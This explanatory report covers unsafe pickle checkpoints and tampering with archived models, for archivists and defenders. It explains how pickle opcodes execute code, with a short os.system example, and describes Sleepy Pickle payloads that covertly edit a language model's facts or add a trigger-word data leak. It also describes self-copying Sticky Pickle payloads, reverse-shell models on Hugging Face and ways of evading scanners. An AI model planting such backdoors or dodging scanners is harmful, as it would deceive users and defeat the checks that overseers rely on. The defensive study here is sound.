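# Unsafe file formats and tampering in archived AI model checkpoints

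## What is a model checkpoint, and why can loading one run a program?

A model checkpoint is a file, or a set of files, that holds the numbers a machine-learning model has learned, sometimes with the state needed to resume training. Companies, research groups and archives keep checkpoints so that someone can later run the model again, examine it or compare it with its successors. Many checkpoints are in pickle, a format built into the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions, and when a researcher opens it with the ordinary loading command, the researcher's computer carries them out with the researcher's permissions. Anyone who could alter the file before it reached an archive, or while it was stored there, could have added their own instructions, which would run when a researcher loaded the file, even thirty years later.

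An archive can copy a checkpoint, move it between disks and check it for damage for decades without running any code it contains, because these tasks treat the file as plain bytes. The danger comes when someone loads the file, which may be long after everyone who knew its history has left.

Pickle is still common in new models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. All were created between July 2025 and June 2026, and each had more than 1,000 downloads a month. The study found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 of the repositories (9.3%). The most popular, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month. Older collections probably contain far more. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of software that reads pickle, cites an estimate that 80% of openly shared models in 2023 used the format. The two figures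 count different things, so the gap between them does not measure a decline. Another study cited in *PickleFuzzer* found that monthly downloads of pickle repositories rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025.

### What a checkpoint holds

The numbers a model learns are its weights, and software stores them as tensors. A tensor is a named array of numbers with a number type (its dtype, for instance 32-bit floating point) and a shape, such as 2 rows by 4 columns. *Serialization semantics* (2026), a manual page for the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, includes a small model with two layers and four tensors: `l0.weight` (2 by 4), `l0.bias` (2 numbers), `l1.weight` (1 by 2) and `l1.bias` (1 number), for a total of thirteen numbers. A large language model has the same kind of list, with hundreds of names or more and billions of numbers.

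PyTorch calls such a list a state dict. It is a dictionary that maps names to tensors, without the Python object that uses them. It can also hold buffers, which are arrays that training updates outside the usual learning step. For example, the state dict of a batch-normalisation layer, which rescales the values passing through it, contains a weight and a bias, as well as buffers for a running mean, a running variance and a count of the batches processed. All of these belong in an archived copy, since the layer can give different results without them.

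Serialization turns objects in memory into bytes on disk, and deserialization does the reverse. When the format is pickle, Python programmers also call these "pickling" and "unpickling".

A file hash is a short cryptographic fingerprint computed from every byte in a file. If a single bit changes, so does the fingerprint, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. An archive that records the hash at intake can therefore show, thirty years later, that it still has the file it received. The hash doesn't show whether the file was clean when it arrived.

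By default, PyTorch writes a CRC32 checksum for each record in a file, which helps to catch accidental damage. Anyone who deliberately edits a record can quickly recompute its checksum, so an archive needs to keep a fingerprint outside the file. The documentation for Python's *pickle* module suggests signing the data with HMAC, a kind of fingerprint that only the holder of a secret key can produce.

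### The pickle machine

A comment in Python's source code defines a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". The machine is a small interpreter inside Python that executes the file's instructions in order from the first byte. Each instruction, or opcode, is one byte, and some have an argument right after them.

The machine stores objects in two places, a stack and a memo. The stack is a pile of Python objects. Some opcodes put an object on top, and others take objects off and combine them. The memo is a numbered list where the machine can keep an object for later use. If one object appears twice in the saved data, the memo lets the machine restore a single shared object instead of two copies. The machine executes each opcode once, in order, until it reaches STOP. The object then on top of the stack is the loaded object.

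By itself this machine can do very little, because it has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. *Never a dill moment*, a 2021 article by the security company Trail of Bits, adds that it keeps instructions separate from working data, so a pickle cannot rewrite itself while it runs. The article concedes that a reader might reasonably wonder how such a format could be unsafe.

The answer lies in a few opcodes that reach out of the machine into Python proper. Two of them do most of the work:

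- GLOBAL has two lines of text after it, the name of a Python module and the name of something in that module. The machine imports the module and puts the function or class of that name on the stack. (A newer opcode, STACK_GLOBAL, does the same with names it takes from the stack.)
- REDUCE takes two objects off the stack, a function and a set of arguments. It calls the function with those arguments and puts the result on the stack.

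The called function runs in the ordinary Python interpreter, outside the limits of the pickle machine, so it can use loops and conditions, access files and open network connections.

Qin and colleagues sort the sensitive opcodes into three groups: those that import, those that invoke and those that alter. Besides REDUCE, the second group includes NEWOBJ, which creates an instance of a class, and BUILD, which restores an object's saved state, sometimes by calling a method that the object's class defines for that purpose. The third group includes SETITEM and APPEND, which add items to dictionaries and lists. In a safe file, these are the model's own dictionaries and lists, but a malicious file can use the same opcodes to change objects that were already in the running Python program before loading began.

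Trail of Bits points out that importing a module can be enough for an attack, even without a function call, because Python runs a module's top-level code when it first imports it. This attack is more limited because the module must already be on the victim's machine.

### A pickle that prints two words

Python's manual contains a complete example that is only 35 bytes long:

```
cos
system
(S'echo hello world'
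tR.
```

The function it imports, `os.system`, passes a line of text to the operating system as a command. The command here is `echo`, which prints the text that follows it. The table lists the machine's stack, from the bottom up, at each of the six opcodes.

| Bytes | Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `c`, then `os` and `system` on separate lines | GLOBAL | Imports the module `os` and pushes its function `system` | `os.system` |
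| `(` | MARK | Pushes a marker | `os.system`, marker |
| `S'echo hello world'` | STRING | Pushes the text | `os.system`, marker, `'echo hello world'` |
| `t` | TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into one tuple, a fixed list of values | `os.system`, `('echo hello world',)` |
| `R` | REDUCE | Calls `os.system` with the tuple as its arguments; the words appear on the screen | `0` |
| `.` | STOP | Takes the top object and returns it | empty |

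Loading this file prints "hello world" and returns 0, the operating system's code for a command that succeeded. Any other command would work in place of `echo`, including one that deletes files or downloads a larger program.

A stray 0 where a model should be would give the attack away, but an attacker can easily avoid that. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, a page for users of the site, shows how. The example starts from an ordinary pickle of one sentence of text and places a few extra instructions in front, which import Python's `exec` function and call it. On loading, the extra instructions print a message, and then the program receives the original sentence, intact. The stack explains why. REDUCE leaves the result of `exec` at the bottom, the original instructions pile their own object on top, and STOP returns only the top object. A researcher who loaded a checkpoint prepared in this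 way would get a working model and might notice nothing. (The added instructions can also change the model itself as it loads.)

A pickle can refer to functions by name but cannot contain the code of new ones, so an attacker has to use functions already on the machine. One of these is `exec`, which runs program text passed to it, so the file can carry a program of any length as an ordinary string.

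Python also includes a tool, `pickletools`, that lists the opcodes in a file without executing them. An archivist can run it with `python -m pickletools` followed by the file name. The similar command `python -m pickle` is unsafe because, in Python 3.14 and possibly earlier versions, it loads the file to display its contents, which runs any hostile instructions in it.

### Why the format has this power

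Pickle's designers wanted it to save nearly all the kinds of object that Python programmers define, so a fixed list of types would not be enough. Pickle therefore lets each class define a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and its arguments. Calling the function with those arguments should rebuild the object. When pickle saves the object, it records the function's name and the arguments. When pickle loads the file, the REDUCE opcode calls the function.

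*PickleBall* (2025), a paper on safer loading, illustrates this with a toy machine-learning library whose tensor class registers a function, `read_weights_to_tensor`, to run at loading. Real checkpoints work the same way. A benign PyTorch file imports one of PyTorch's own functions and calls it to rebuild each tensor. Import and call opcodes alone therefore don't indicate an attack, so an inspector has to check which function the file imports and what arguments it passes.

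JSON, a common text format, can describe numbers, strings, lists and dictionaries but not custom classes, and loading an untrusted JSON file does not in itself let anyone run code. Qin and colleagues call formats like JSON data-based and formats like pickle code-based. Safetensors is a data-based format made for tensors.

Python's developers have long known about the problem. Early versions of pickle checked whether a function was marked as safe before calling it. The developers removed those checks in Python 2.3 and, in the words of a comment in Python's source code, gave up "any pretense" that loading untrusted pickles might be safe. According to the comment, nobody had done a sufficient security analysis, and no use of pickle justified the effort. The manual now opens with a warning: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust."

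Python's warning also covers data that someone could have tampered with. This is harder for an archive to rule out, because even if the depositor is honest, someone could have altered the file on the server it came from, during transfer, or on any system that has held it since.

### Inside a PyTorch file

Since version 1.6, PyTorch's saving function, `torch.save`, has by default written an uncompressed ZIP archive, usually with a name ending in `.pt` or `.pth`. PyTorch's manual gives the layout:

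```
checkpoint.pth
├── data.pkl     the pickle instructions
├── byteorder    "little" or "big" (since PyTorch 2.1)
├── data/
│   ├── 0        a storage: raw bytes
│   ├── 1        another storage
│   └── …
└── version      a version number from the time of saving
```

A storage is the raw block of bytes that holds the data for one or more tensors. Storages contain only numbers and make up nearly all of a large checkpoint. The instructions are in `data.pkl`, which is much smaller.

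PyTorch connects the two parts using persistent IDs, a pickle feature for referring to objects outside the instruction stream. When the pickle machine reaches a persistent ID, it passes the ID to PyTorch, which finds the matching storage under `data/`. The next instructions call PyTorch's rebuilding function with that storage, a starting position and a shape. An archive cannot make the file safe by deleting `data.pkl`, because that would also remove the tensors' names and shapes, leaving the storages as unlabelled blocks of bytes.

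Storages and tensors do not always match one to one. In an example from the manual, one tensor holds the numbers 1 to 9 and a second is a view of every other number in the first. PyTorch writes a single storage for both. After loading, doubling the values in the second tensor also changes the first, just as it would have before saving. In another example, a program saves a tensor of five numbers taken from an array of 999, and PyTorch writes all 999 to the file. So a checkpoint can contain numbers that are not part of any of its named tensors.

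The `byteorder` entry records the order in which the saving computer arranged the bytes of each number. Files from before PyTorch 2.1 lack this entry, so the loader uses the byte order of the machine it is running on unless the user sets another. This seldom causes trouble because most computers today use the same order, but recording it would help an archive that keeps files for decades. The one exception to this layout is for tensors on certain devices, such as those that use Google's XLA compiler. PyTorch puts their numbers inside the pickle itself, and the `data/` folder may be missing.

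The layout has stayed the same in recent versions. The current manual page, from May 2026, lists the same entries as PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* for version 2.6. Loading changed in version 2.6, when the loading function, `torch.load`, began defaulting to a restricted mode called `weights_only`. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, the notice that announced the switch, calls the previous default "inherently unsafe". Version 2.13, released in July, added support for opening safetensors files directly (PyTorch, 2026). The manual page for *torch.load* still tells users never to load data from an untrusted source.

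### Saving the numbers or saving the whole model

A PyTorch user can pass `torch.save` either a state dict or the entire model object. The two files have the same ZIP layout and often the same extension, but the one containing the entire model object is much more likely to stop loading over time.

A state dict file holds tensors and their names. To run the model, someone builds an empty model from its source code and then copies the tensors in with a function called `load_state_dict`. If the source code is lost, the names and numbers are still readable, and a researcher may be able to work out the model's structure from them with enough work.

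When someone saves a whole model object, the pickle also refers to the model's class. Python stores the names of classes and functions in the file, but not their code. When loading the file, Python looks for the recorded module and the class within it, and loading fails if either is missing. This can happen to a laboratory's own files if it renames the module's folder after saving them.

An archived model can also load without an error under a later version of its code and then compute something different. This can happen because pickle normally restores an object by creating an empty instance of its class and filling in the saved attributes, usually without running the class's set-up code. Python's developers chose this design so that programmers could fix a bug in a class and still load older objects.

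PyTorch's developers recommend saving only the state dict, for compatibility. This does not make the file safe, because `torch.save` uses pickle for state dicts as well as whole models, and an attacker can add instructions to either. But a loader that only reads state dicts can be restricted more tightly. A state dict that no one has tampered with calls only a few well-known functions, while a whole model may need any class its author wrote. For old checkpoints that contain a whole model, the manual recommends switching the restricted mode off.

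When a research model is saved as a whole object, code that an attacker adds to the file could well keep working after the model can no longer be loaded. According to the comments in Python's source code, the meaning of an opcode never changes, and new versions of Python can read every older pickle. The attacker's instructions typically use basic functions such as `exec`, which are likely to exist for as long as Python does. The model, however, depends on a laboratory's private code, which may be gone in five years.

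### Older PyTorch files

Before PyTorch 1.6, `torch.save` wrote several pickles one after another, followed by the raw storages, rather than a ZIP archive. PyTorch's source code still contains the constants for this format: a long "magic number" that identifies the file, the format version 1001, and version 2 of pickle's own encoding. The magic number is itself a pickle, so the loader has to unpickle something before it can confirm the file's format.

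The earliest PyTorch files were TAR archives, another way of bundling files. An early reply in the forum thread *Is new serialization format documented?* described the contents as four "binary blobs" and explained that PyTorch depended on pickle to save the objects. Qin and colleagues note that PyTorch can still find and load a pickle inside a TAR archive.

The first few bytes of a file are a better guide to its format than its date or extension. A ZIP archive normally begins with the letters PK, and a PyTorch file in the pre-1.6 layout begins with the hexadecimal bytes 80 02, where 80 is the pickle opcode that marks the encoding version. An archivist can read these bytes with any hex viewer, without loading the file. A recent file may still use the pre-1.6 layout, because `torch.save` has an option to produce it. Among the files that Qin and colleagues suspected of being pickle-based from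 their extensions, 1,266 had no valid scan result from Hugging Face. Of these, 685 needed pickle to load, 580 did not, and one was inaccessible.

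## How can a checkpoint be changed while its stored weights stay the same?

When a researcher loads a PyTorch file, the resulting model depends on the numbers in the file's storages, the instructions in `data.pkl` that assemble those numbers into named tensors, and the installed software that the instructions call. Changing the instructions or the software can change the model without altering the stored weights, so an archive that checks only the weights can miss these changes.

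### Changes to the storages

The simplest way to tamper with a model is to overwrite some of its stored numbers. A failing disk can do the same by accident. An archive can detect both by keeping a hash of each storage. Any ordinary ZIP tool can extract `data/0`, `data/1` and the rest as plain bytes, so computing these hashes doesn't require loading the model.

A storage hash can also change when the model does not. PyTorch gives the example of a five-number tensor whose file contains all 999 numbers of the original array. The other 994 belong to no named tensor, so altering one of them changes the storage's hash but not the tensor. An archive should still investigate such a change, because something has altered the file.

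If every storage hash matches, the numbers are intact. They may still end up in the wrong places in the model.

### Changes to the instructions

For each storage, `data.pkl` contains a persistent ID with five parts: the word "storage", the storage's type, a key such as `0`, the device that held the storage (such as the CPU), and how many numbers the storage holds. The PyTorch 2.6 source code shows that the loader appends the key to `data/` and reads the entry with that name. The loader has no independent record of which storage belongs to which tensor, so it follows `data.pkl`.

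Take a small model with two tensors, `first` and `second`. Each is 2 by 2 and has its own 16-byte storage. The model multiplies its input by `first` and then multiplies the result by `second`. Someone edits `data.pkl` so that each name points to the other storage:

| Storage | Numbers in it | Tensor before the edit | Tensor after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `data/0` | 1, 2, 3, 4 | `first` | `second` |
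| `data/1` | 0, 1, 1, 0 | `second` | `first` |

For the input (1, 0), the original model multiplies by `first` to get (1, 3), then `second` swaps the two numbers, so the output is (3, 1). The edited model does the swap before the other multiplication, so (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and the output is (2, 4).

The edit exchanges two characters, the keys `0` and `1`, so the file stays the same length. The two tensors have the same shape and number type, so the loader reports no error. The hashes of both storages also stay the same. A tool that scans for dangerous functions would find nothing, since the edited instructions call the same PyTorch functions as before. A tensor manifest made before the edit would expose the swap, because it records a hash beside each tensor's name.

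Large language models have many tensors that could be swapped this way, because they repeat the same kind of layer dozens of times and the matching tensors in different layers usually have the same shape.

Other small edits change the model without touching a storage. The instructions give each tensor a stride, which is the number of places to move through the storage to reach the next row and the next column. For `first`, these steps are 2 and 1. If someone swaps them, the loader swaps the matrix's rows and columns, and the output for (1, 0) becomes (2, 1). Someone can also change the storage's type, which determines how the loader interprets the bytes. The common number types float16 and bfloat16 both use two bytes per number, but the bytes that represent 1 in float16 represent 0.0078125 in bfloat16.

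One such edit changes the `byteorder` entry, which is stored outside `data.pkl`, from "little" to "big". A loader on an ordinary computer then reverses the bytes of every number, so the 32-bit floating-point number 1 becomes roughly 5 × 10⁻⁴¹. A researcher would soon notice that this model was useless, but swapping two similar layers might do subtler damage.

### Sleepy Pickle

An attacker who adds a payload to the instructions can make much more precise changes. In 2024, Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* introduced a technique called Sleepy Pickle and demonstrated it on GPT-2-XL, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

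The company's researchers worked out a change to a small subset of the weights that would make the model treat "Drinking bleach cures the flu" as a fact and leave its other knowledge intact. They used a modified version of Rank One Model Editing, a method for rewriting individual facts in a language model. They put the change in a payload and added it to a pickle file containing the unmodified model. When someone loads the file, the payload changes the copy of the model in memory, while the stored weights stay the same.

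The researchers could limit the addition to under 0.1% of the file's size by keeping the change small. GPT-2-XL has about 1.5 billion weights, which take up about 6 gigabytes at four bytes each, so 0.1% is about 6 megabytes. A rank-one edit can take up far less space, because it alters a whole matrix using two lists of numbers, one as long as a row and one as long as a column. An archivist is unlikely to notice such a small difference in file size.

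The payload also checked the computer's timezone and altered the model only if the timezone matched its target. A researcher who tested the file in a different timezone would have found an ordinary GPT-2-XL. Trail of Bits notes that a payload could check the date instead. An archived file with such a payload could pass every test at intake and produce an altered model when loaded years later.

In two further demonstrations, the payload replaced part of the model's code in memory without changing the weights, so even comparing the weights in memory with the stored ones would have shown no difference. One of the altered models recorded the private text that users gave it, then returned all of it when an input contained a secret trigger word. The other added malicious links to its summaries of web pages. Trail of Bits built all three attacks as proofs of concept.

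An attacker has a practical reason to target the model, which is always within the payload's reach. If the payload attacks the computer instead, a firewall, limited permissions or an isolated machine may keep it from doing much damage, and the attacker cannot see in advance which of these are in place. Isolation therefore protects an archive's computers better than its research. Someone could spend months on an isolated machine studying a model that a payload altered at the start.

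### Why comparing the weights misses it

Trail of Bits says that a static comparison, which examines stored files without loading them, cannot detect these changes. If an archivist extracts the storages from the tampered file and compares them with those from a clean copy, they match byte for byte, because the altered weights exist only in the memory of the program that loaded the file.

The payload, the set of instructions that alters the model, is still in the checkpoint. The company's article describes the attack as leaving no trace on disk, but that is true only of the altered model. If the archivist compares the complete files, `data.pkl` and the file hashes will differ, however small the payload is.

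This works only if the archive has a clean copy or a hash from before the tampering. A hash taken at intake doesn't help if someone added the payload before the laboratory deposited the file. A hash that the laboratory published at release is more useful because it also covers the time between release and intake.

The payload can be in a separate file from the model. Trail of Bits points out that a pickle file containing no model can corrupt other models if a program loads them together. A deposit might include training settings or the optimiser's state as separate pickle files, and any of these could carry the payload. An archive should record a hash for each of these files as well as for the checkpoint.

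### Sticky Pickle

A Sleepy Pickle payload will probably disappear if someone loads the model, trains it further and saves the result, because saving creates a new file that the attacker does not control. The second part of Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* describes a variant, Sticky Pickle, that copies its payload into the new file when a user saves the compromised model as pickle again. The payload can then pass to each later version, including versions made by people who never handled the original.

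The payload can also change its appearance with every copy while keeping the same effect, so an archive that found one infected file could not rely on searching for the same bytes to find others. Trail of Bits says a malicious pickle can also compromise other pickle files and models on the same computer. In 2024, the company knew of no earlier demonstration of this kind of persistence and concealment in pickle attacks.

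Archives may have ordinary reasons to re-save a checkpoint, such as converting it from the pre-1.6 layout to the ZIP layout. If a hidden payload runs during loading, it may copy itself into the new file. Any weights it edited in memory will become the new file's stored weights, and they will stay there even if someone later removes the payload. Saving to a data-only format would leave out the payload but keep the edited weights.

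A hash of the new file would not reveal any of this, because it is computed from the file as the archivist saved it. The archivist can find the edited weights by comparing the new file with the original, whose storages still contain the unedited numbers.

### Changes to the software

An unchanged pickle file can produce a different model, because the machine that loads it supplies the code for the functions and classes it refers to. If that code is missing, the file usually fails to load, but if the code has changed, there may be no error.

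Yu (2016), in *Model trained in 0.17 gives entirely different results in 0.15*, reported such a case to the mailing list of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. Yu's team trained classifiers on a laptop with version 0.17 of the library, saved them as pickle files, and loaded the files on a computer cluster with version 0.15. On the same test data, the model gave class 1 a probability of 97.3% and class 0 a probability of 2.7% on the laptop, but the two figures were swapped on the cluster. Andreas Mueller replied for the library that it gave no general guarantee that a model built with one version would work in another.

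Yu's models were saved in a newer version of scikit-learn and loaded in an older one, which Mueller called especially tricky. Archived models will usually be loaded in a newer version than the one that saved them. scikit-learn's current manual page, *Model persistence*, warns that loading a model from a different version is unsupported, whether that version is older or newer. The file may still load, but then give "different and unexpected results" or crash Python. scikit-learn now shows a warning when the versions differ, which includes the version that saved the model.

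The manual advises keeping four things with a pickled model:

- a reference to a fixed copy of the training data
- the source code that produced the model
- the version numbers of scikit-learn and the packages it depends on
- the model's cross-validation score, which measures its accuracy on parts of the training data held back during training.

The score lets someone who rebuilds the model check that it performs about as well as before, which a file hash cannot do. In Yu's case, a single saved prediction would have revealed the problem.

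PyTorch has changed in similar ways. In version 1.5 and earlier, its division function, `torch.div`, rounded down when given two integers, so 5 divided by 3 gave 1. In version 1.7 the answer is 1.6667. The function `torch.full` creates a tensor filled with one value. It used to always return floating-point numbers, but now returns integers if the value is an integer. A model whose code relied on the old behaviour could load with its weights unchanged and produce different results.

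PyTorch preserves the old behaviour of both functions for models saved in TorchScript, a format that stores a model's operations along with its weights. An ordinary pickle checkpoint does not contain those operations, so the functions behave as they do in whichever version of PyTorch is installed.

The rules for reading the stored numbers can also change. According to a warning in the PyTorch 2.6 source code, the default byte order for files without a `byteorder` entry changed on machines that store the most significant byte first, from the machine's own order to the opposite one. PyTorch's current manual still lists the machine's own order as the default. The change could make an old checkpoint from one of these machines unreadable until somebody sets the order by hand.

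Some old files still load only because developers added code to support them. PyTorch renamed an internal module from `torch.tensor` to `torch._tensor`, and its ZIP loader contains a table that redirects the old name to the new one. A laboratory that renamed a module in its own code would have to add a similar redirect for its old checkpoints.

The layout that PyTorch used before version 1.6 had a safeguard that the ZIP layout lacks. A file containing a whole model could also include the source code of the model's classes. The loader for these older files compares the saved source with the installed code and warns the user if they differ. It can also write a patch to restore the original. Saving the source was optional, but an old checkpoint that includes it may hold the only surviving copy of a model's code.

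Pickle can also refer to a function by number, which Python looks up in a registry, a table kept by the running program. As Qin and colleagues point out, the function Python finds can depend on the registry's contents at that moment, so the same instruction could call different functions on two machines.

The changes described so far came from developers who meant no harm, but an attacker can also tamper with the software. On April 30, 2026, two new releases of PyTorch Lightning, a library for organising the training of PyTorch models, turned out to contain code for stealing credentials such as access keys. In an advisory published in GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026), the developers told users to delete versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 and go back to 2.6.1. The code ran whenever a program imported the library, according to *PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 / 2.6.3 Compromised on PyPI* (NewMaxx, 2026).

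If a checkpoint refers to a Lightning class, an unrestricted loader imports the library to find it. Loading a clean checkpoint could therefore have started the attack on a machine with either malicious release installed. An archive that stores old software alongside its checkpoints also needs hashes for the software, ideally ones the developers published.

### What hashes and checksums detect

A program computes the CRC-32 checksum of an entry in a PyTorch ZIP file by treating the entry's bits as one long binary number and dividing it by a fixed number, using arithmetic without carrying between columns. It then stores the 32-bit remainder.

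CRC-32 detects accidental damage well. It catches every error that falls within 32 consecutive bits, and more scattered random damage has only about one chance in 4.3 billion of leaving the remainder unchanged.

An attacker can recompute the checksum after an edit, since the calculation needs no secret key, and ordinary ZIP software does this automatically. Keeping the original checksums in a separate list would not solve the problem, because the arithmetic is simple enough that an attacker who can choose four bytes of an entry can give it any checksum, including the original one. A modern hash function such as SHA-256 has no such known weakness.

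PyTorch's own loader does little to detect even accidental changes to a file. In about 2020, PyTorch developer davidriazati turned off the CRC-32 checks on reading in *Fix some bugs with zipfile serialization*, after the library PyTorch used to read ZIP files had reported a wrong checksum in a file that two other tools accepted. The current manual indicates that `torch.load` will still open a file whose checksums are wrong.

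To use the checksums, an archive therefore has to test them itself, for example with the command `unzip -t`, which reads every entry without running anything in it. An intact file may still fail this test if it was saved with PyTorch's checksum calculation turned off.

The table compares these checks on the assumption that the archive keeps its hashes where the attacker cannot alter them, that it computed the storage hashes before the change, and that someone runs each check.

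| Change | Storage hashes | File hash from before the change | File hash from after the change | ZIP checksum (CRC-32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disk error damages a storage | Detect it | Detects it | Misses it | Almost always detects it |
| An attacker overwrites weights in a storage | Detect it | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it if the attacker updates the checksum |
| An attacker swaps two storages in `data.pkl` | Miss it | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it if the attacker updates the checksum |
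| An attacker adds a payload to `data.pkl`, as in Sleepy Pickle | Miss it | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it if the attacker updates the checksum |
| The loading machine has different or malicious software | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

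## What malicious model files have been found on public hubs?

Since at least 2022, people have uploaded malicious model files to Hugging Face, where anyone with an account can publish a model. Security companies and university researchers have found a few hundred models there that run hidden code when loaded. Most seem to be harmless tests by other researchers. A smaller number give an attacker control of the user's computer or install malware, but published reports rarely identify a victim.

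### Reverse shells in 2024

In early 2024, the software company JFrog checked new models on Hugging Face several times a day. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 models with harmful payloads. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news summary, reported that 95% of them were PyTorch models and the rest used TensorFlow Keras, another machine-learning library.

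JFrog described these payloads as real and harmful, but the same article says that most "malicious" payloads on the site came from researchers and bug-bounty hunters (people rewarded for reporting flaws) trying to show that they could run code. One payload opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog later gave a journalist a much lower figure by email, saying that 10 of the models were "truly malicious", according to Ars Technica's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (March 2024).

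JFrog's main example was `baller423/goober2`, a PyTorch model from a new user. When someone loaded it, its payload opened a reverse shell, in which the victim's computer connects to the attacker's and accepts commands from it. The payload first checked the operating system. On Linux or a Mac, it connected to a fixed internet address and attached a command line to the connection, running in the background so the model could keep loading. On Windows, it retried until it connected, then started PowerShell, a Windows command tool, and passed commands and results back and forth.

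The address belonged to KREONET, a South Korean research network, so JFrog suspected that the uploader was a researcher. JFrog then found the same payload, with other addresses, in models from the account `star23`. The page for one of these models, `baller13`, told visitors not to download it. Users reported another, `baller8`, as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it. JFrog took these reports as a sign that the users were victims, although they could have spotted the payload without running it.

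To learn what the attacker wanted, JFrog set up an isolated computer with fake passwords and connected it to the attacker's server. The connection ended after a day, and no commands had arrived. The file may have been a researcher's test, or the attacker may have recognised the trap. JFrog argues that even a researcher should not publish a working attack that connects to a real address. If the connection works, whoever controls the other end can read the victim's files.

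### Two systematic searches

Two academic teams searched Hugging Face more systematically in 2024. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool called MalHug, which the team built and ran for three months on a copy of the site at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The copy contained 705,991 public model repositories, of which 133,058 held no model files.

MalHug examines a pickle file without running it. It extracts the instructions, looks for risky opcodes and functions, and translates suspicious files into readable Python. It then traces how data moves through that code. For example, code that reads a password and sends it to a website would count as suspicious. The tool also looks for known patterns, such as common reverse-shell commands. Experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand.

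The team found 91 malicious models, uploaded between March 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 76 were in pickle-based formats, and the other 15 were Keras models with a Lambda layer, a part of the model that can contain any Python function the model's author chooses. The team counted about 363,000 pickle-based models on the site and found roughly one in every 4,800 to be malicious. Some of the code that MalHug identified came from researchers' harmless experiments, but the team does not say how many of the 91 models contain such code.

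Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, took the opposite approach and loaded the models. They opened 12,973 of them inside Docker containers, which separate a program from the rest of the computer, and recorded what each one did. Their tool, which later papers call ModelTracer, flagged any file that used a network connection, started another program or changed a file's permissions. It flagged 86 files, and the researchers judged 14 of them malicious after examining the code:

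- nine opened a reverse shell, using the same code with different addresses
- three opened a web browser and printed a message
- one listed the files in the current folder
- one printed "pwnd!", hacker slang for a successful break-in.

The last five did no real damage. Two of the browser files contained a comment about cleaning up "to be extra sneaky", which the researchers read as a sign that someone was testing the method.

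The other 72 flagged files only opened and closed a connection to their own machine. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), a later paper on detection, explains that ModelTracer lacked the context to tell harmless system calls from harmful ones.

The totals from JFrog and the two academic teams probably include some of the same files, so adding them would exaggerate the problem. The nine reverse shells that Casey and colleagues found use nearly the same code as `goober2`. Ten of Zhao and colleagues' 91 models came from `star23`, with addresses in Sri Lanka, Germany, Poland and elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues also illustrate their method with a file from `MustEr`, an account that JFrog's researchers used to test Hugging Face's scanner.

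Both searches could have missed hostile files. Casey and colleagues checked 383 randomly chosen models by hand and found nothing malicious, but a sample that size could come back clean even if the search had missed about 100 malicious files among the 12,973. ModelTracer monitors a model only while it loads, so it could miss a payload that waits for a particular date or timezone. A delay would not hide a payload from MalHug, which reads the instructions without running them, but MalHug relies on a list of unsafe functions that its developers acknowledge may be incomplete.

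Hostile files are rare even though they are not hard to make. Casey and colleagues took copies of models that people had saved with `torch.save` and inserted a harmless payload that wrote the word "HACKED" to a file. The payload ran in 7,646 of 8,058 files. Most failures happened because a software library the model needed was missing. The researchers kept the altered files private.

### Demonstrations, false alarms and real attacks

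Files that a hub labels unsafe can be harmless. Qin and colleagues found 21 pickle files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in the popular recent repositories they studied. They inspected all 21 by hand and found them benign. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that detect objects in images. These files rebuild the model using `getattr`, a function that retrieves part of a Python object by name. An attacker can also use `getattr` to reach a dangerous function.

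The team also inspected the 685 pickle files without a valid scan result and again found nothing malicious. It did not report inspecting the 2,998 files that Hugging Face had labelled "caution". All these files came from popular repositories, whereas many of the known malicious files came from new or obscure accounts. The results are therefore reassuring about widely used models but are weaker evidence about the rest of the site.

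Researchers' collections of malicious models contain mistakes too. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) identified a file in the PickleBall collection that was labeled malicious but had no malicious payload. Qin and colleagues ran it in an isolated environment, reached the same conclusion and left it out of their tests.

Larger totals may also overstate the number of real attacks. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog study that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. If the proportion of real attacks were the same as in JFrog's 2024 figures, about 40 of the 400 would be real attacks, but the proportion may have changed.

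The payload often reveals its author's purpose. A payload that opens a calculator only proves that the code ran, while one that steals passwords has no such innocent use. Reverse shells are harder to judge because they appear in both researchers' tests and criminals' attacks.

### Pickle attacks since 2025

In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that contained reverse shells and had no "unsafe" label. Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours of the company's report. ReversingLabs published the case in February and named the technique nullifAI. It named no victims and thought the models looked more like a test of a new method than an attack, partly because they did not imitate any popular model.

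The uploader had compressed the files with 7z instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP, so `torch.load` could not open them by default, and anyone who wanted to run the model would have had to unpack it first. The 7z format is probably also why Hugging Face's scanner did not flag the files.

The pickle instructions were also broken. The payload came first, and an error soon afterwards stopped the rest of the object from loading. ReversingLabs reproduced the effect by adding a single faulty byte near the end of a test file. The scanner reported an error but did not identify the dangerous function. When the researchers loaded the file, Python also reported an error, but only after the payload had run and written a new file to the disk. An archivist who gets an error when opening an old checkpoint therefore cannot assume that no malicious code ran. Hugging Face has since changed the scanner to detect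 threats in broken files.

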